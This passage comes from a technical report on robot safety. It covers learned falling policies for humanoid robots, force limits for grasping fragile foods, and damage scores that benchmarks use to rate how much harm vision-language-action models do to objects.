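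Shi and colleagues had earlier rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms. It learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which the researchers thought would probably break the real joints. Joint loads matter here because, as in the elbow example, the motor torque can be zero in a straight-arm landing while the bearings carry the full load.

During training, the pushes became stronger and the starting poses more varied. For testing, the researchers simulated 162 situations about 100 times each per method, combining pushes of 350 to 750 N, eight directions, different walking speeds and failed motors. The learned policy had lower contact forces and kinetic energy than the ordinary walking policy, a limp robot and a robot that held its default pose. The robot that held its pose had slightly lower speeds at the joint limits than the learned policy, probably because the learned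 policy actively used its joints to break the fall. Shi and colleagues present these comparisons in charts, without percentage reductions.

The learned policy also moved contact force from the head, torso and pelvis to the wrists. SafeFall instead makes the same type of robot turn its hands upward and land on its elbows, because Meng and colleagues treat hands as fragile. Which fall is better depends on whether the robot's arms end in delicate fingers or simple stumps.

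In the hardware test, a researcher pushed a real G1 while it walked in place and switched on the falling policy at the same moment. The robot formed the same triangle with its arms. The test did not measure the loads or record damage, and it did not require predicting a fall.

### Who recorded actual damage

Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) did use damage records when designing a third falling policy, in *Robot Crash Course*. Their 16 kg two-legged robot had suffered most of its damage at the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows, so they gave these parts weights of 4, 3 and 2 in the contact penalty and gave the pelvis and legs a weight of 1. The head therefore counts four times as much as the pelvis, compared with 2,000 times as much as the torso in SafeFall.

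In a test of such weights, a simulated battery pack on the robot's back was marked as fragile. The 95th percentile of the force on the battery fell from 3,322 to 811 N, and in most falls the battery did not touch the ground. The real robot then fell into ten different poses and showed no noticeable damage. This is direct evidence that the robot can survive such falls, but the hardware test had no comparison robot falling without the policy.

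The padding study has the clearest damage record because it compares broken and intact hardware. In its laboratory tests, a 5 kg weight dropped from 1 m hit an unpadded force sensor with 86.8 kN. Padding reduced this to 25.8 kN at 6 mm thick and 11.2 kN at 12 mm. After 40 drops, the unpadded joint had cracked the concrete under it, while the padded joint had left no visible mark.

### Why the limit belongs to the object

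The limit on contact with an object depends on the object's strength, stiffness and value. Strength determines the load at which it breaks. Stiffness determines how small an error can produce that load. If a gripper closes 0.1 mm too far, the force rises by 0.1 N on a sponge (stiffness 1 N/mm) but by 100 N on a piece of glass (1,000 N/mm). Value determines how much the robot should slow down, or risk failing its task, to avoid breaking the object. An egg may crack more easily than a window pane, but the pane costs more to replace. A sturdy table may survive a contact that would destroy both.

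For a grasp, the force also has a lower limit, below which the object slips. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) gives these working ranges:

| Object | Gripping force | Upper limit relative to lower |
|---|---|---|
| Potato chip | 0.9 to 1.8 N | 2 times |
| Tofu | 2 to 5 N | 2.5 times |
| Bag of milk | 1 to 3 N | 3 times |
| Cherry tomato | 0.5 to 7 N | 14 times |

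The chip is the hardest to hold because its range is the narrowest. The researchers also used measurements of their own samples to set deformation limits of 18% for the tofu and 23% for the tomato. They judged damage by eye, and counted a chip as broken only if visible fragments came off. A bruise that appeared on a tomato the next day would not count. The ranges also apply only to similar fingertips, since a narrower finger concentrates the same force on a smaller area.

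Some grippers cannot work within these ranges. The commercial gripper in *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects* (2026) has a lowest force setting of 15 N, more than eight times the chip's upper limit. The researchers added force sensors to its fingertips so their controller could measure the contact directly.

*SAFE* (2026) compared using one grip strength for every object with adjusting the grip when a microphone picked up slipping or cracking. In 46 trials with five objects at various weights, the adjusting grip succeeded 91.3% of the time. A weak fixed grip broke nothing but succeeded only 71.7% of the time, and a strong one prevented all slipping but succeeded only 60.9% of the time. The adjusting method works without advance knowledge of an object's breaking force, but by the time it detects cracking, the object has already begun to fail.

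### Learning to handle fragile objects

Sound can also provide a training signal. *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch* (Nakahara and Calandra, 2025) used it to label how gentle each grasp was in more than 1,500 trials with a robot hand. A network then learned from camera and touch data to predict which grasps would be both stable and gentle. It achieved such grasps 17% more often than a vision-only version. The touch sensors did not need calibration in newtons.

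In simulation, a program can calculate the stress inside an object. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation*, the study that combined a stress penalty with demonstrations, represents tofu as many particles. Its penalty is

−(1/β) × [0.8 × S₁₀ + 0.2 × S_mean]²

where S₁₀ is the median stress among the most stressed 10% of particles, S_mean is the average stress and β is a scaling factor. The average alone would miss a dangerous grasp. In the paper's example, a firm grip across the whole block and a pinch at one corner have nearly the same average stress, but the pinch has a much higher peak. The single highest stress would capture this, but it varies too much from run to run to be a good training signal.

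In simulation, ordinary reinforcement learning lifted a cylinder of tofu in 90% of runs, with a highest stress of about 32,900 Pa. The full method succeeded in 98%, with a highest stress of 16,900 Pa. On the real arm, the researchers lifted a foam block soaked with water and weighed it before and after. The block lost 42% of its water with ordinary learning, 22% with the full method and 10% with a version that omitted the early training on rigid objects. Water loss is a good measure of squeezing, but it does not show whether the stress would have broken tofu. The researchers checked for breakage only by eye, in a few trials with real tofu.

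### A toppled vase and a spilled cup

A vase can break after a contact that the robot barely feels. Suppose a 0.5 kg vase has a base 8 cm wide and the robot's elbow pushes it 25 cm above the table. It starts to tip when the push, multiplied by 25 cm, exceeds the vase's weight multiplied by half the base width:

F = 0.5 × 9.81 × 4 / 25 ≈ 0.8 N

This assumes enough friction to keep the base from sliding. The push is less than half the force that a potato chip can withstand, and a motor-based contact detector with a 29 N threshold, like the one on the parallel robot described earlier, would miss it. If the vase then falls 75 cm to the floor, gravity supplies 3.7 J. The force that breaks the vase acts between the vase and the floor, where the robot has no sensor.

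A spill may involve no unusual force, and the gripper may hold the cup with a safe force throughout. If a cup has a radius of 4 cm and the water is 1 cm below the rim, the water reaches the rim when the cup tilts by arctan(1/4), or 14°. Accelerating the upright cup sideways at about 2.5 m/s² tilts the water's surface by the same angle.

A cost for these accidents therefore has to track objects as well as contacts. It can use the vase's position and tilt, the cup's tilt and acceleration, or water on a laptop.

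### How benchmarks score the damage

Several benchmarks now do this for vision-language-action models. SafeVLA, a 2025 training method for these models, adds safety violations into a cumulative cost and keeps it within a set limit. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cost is defined only for SafeVLA's own simulated environment. The later benchmark *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) also records how long the robot was exposed to risk, to distinguish careful behaviour from lucky success.

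Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every simulated object a health score that starts at 100. At each step, mechanical contact reduces it by

Λ × max(0, αF₁ + βF₂ − L)

Here F₁ is the contact force in line with the object's acceleration, which is large in impacts, and F₂ is the remaining force, which is large when something squeezes a stationary object. The limit L and the sensitivities Λ, α and β are properties of the object. A toppled vase loses health when it lands, even if the robot pushed it lightly. Similar formulas cover heat and liquid. For liquid damage to a laptop, the number of water particles touching it replaces force.

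For an object with a limit of 20 N, with Λ = 0.5 and α = β = 1, a 60 N impact that lasts two steps removes 40 points of health. Pressing with 25 N for 50 steps would remove 125 points, which would destroy the object. The formula does not include the length of a step, so halving the step would roughly double the damage from the same contact unless the user also halved Λ. Users set the object limits by hand, so a health of 60 is useful for comparing policies but does not mean that a real object would be 40% broken.

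GR00T, a pretrained robot model, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%. Using the health loss as a penalty helped other policies learn. One policy's rate of safe success at moving a cup of water rose from 20% to 100%.

They also tested the score on a real arm in a simpler way, using it to remove harmful demonstrations from the training data. In 20 trials of shelving a cereal box and pouring water, unsafe behaviour such as toppling fragile objects or wetting a laptop fell from 75% to 15%. The sample is small, but this is the best hardware evidence in this report that a simulated damage score can prevent accidents to objects.

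Fan and colleagues score existing benchmarks without changing their tasks. Their main limits are 200 N for contact force, 5 mm for moving an object that is not part of the task, and 15° for tilting a held object that could spill. They leave out rules that a task has to break, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. The severity of a violation is

min(1, excess over the limit / (severe level − limit))

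The severe level for force is 400 N, so a 201 N contact scores 0.005, a 300 N contact scores 0.5 and a 500 N contact scores 1.

Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of runs on one set of tabletop tasks, but each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In one group of those tasks, moving an object that wasn't part of the task accounted for 76% to 100% of the violations in successful runs, depending on the model. A force limit alone would have missed most of these violations. Training one model to prefer its own safe successes over its unsafe ones raised its average rate of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%.

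The limits are still crude. A 5 mm nudge is harmless to a mug in the middle of a table but could knock it off if it is near the edge. The 200 N limit comes from the human contact standard and applies to every object, though it is more than 100 times what a potato chip can withstand. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the limits for each object.

### Safe for a hand, unsafe for a chip

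A robot that pinches a human hand with 5 N over 1 cm² is well within the limits for sustained pressing, which are 140 N and at least 190 N/cm². The same pinch would probably break a potato chip, because it is almost three times the highest force that works for handling one.

A robot that presses on a wooden table with 300 N through a 4 cm² pad should not damage the table, because one that can support a seated 75 kg adult can carry about 740 N. But if a hand is trapped between the pad and the table, the same force is more than twice the hand's limit.

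The table below gives the fraction of the limit that remains in both cases, which is the same margin used for pain limits. The figures assume a limit of 740 N for the physical table, although it may be stronger.

| Contact | Person's hand | Object |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N pinch | 0.96 | −1.8 for the chip |
| 300 N press | −1.1 | 0.59 for the table |

A penalty on force alone ranks the 300 N press as 60 times worse than the pinch, even when the press is on the table and the pinch is on the chip. To rank them correctly, the program needs data on what the robot is touching. A robot could look up a limit for each object it recognizes, or take one from an instruction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rule limiting the force on a cable to 5 N. For an unfamiliar object, the program could start with a low limit and raise it if the object slips without deforming. It would still need a separate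 check for objects that other parts of the robot might hit, such as a vase behind its elbow.
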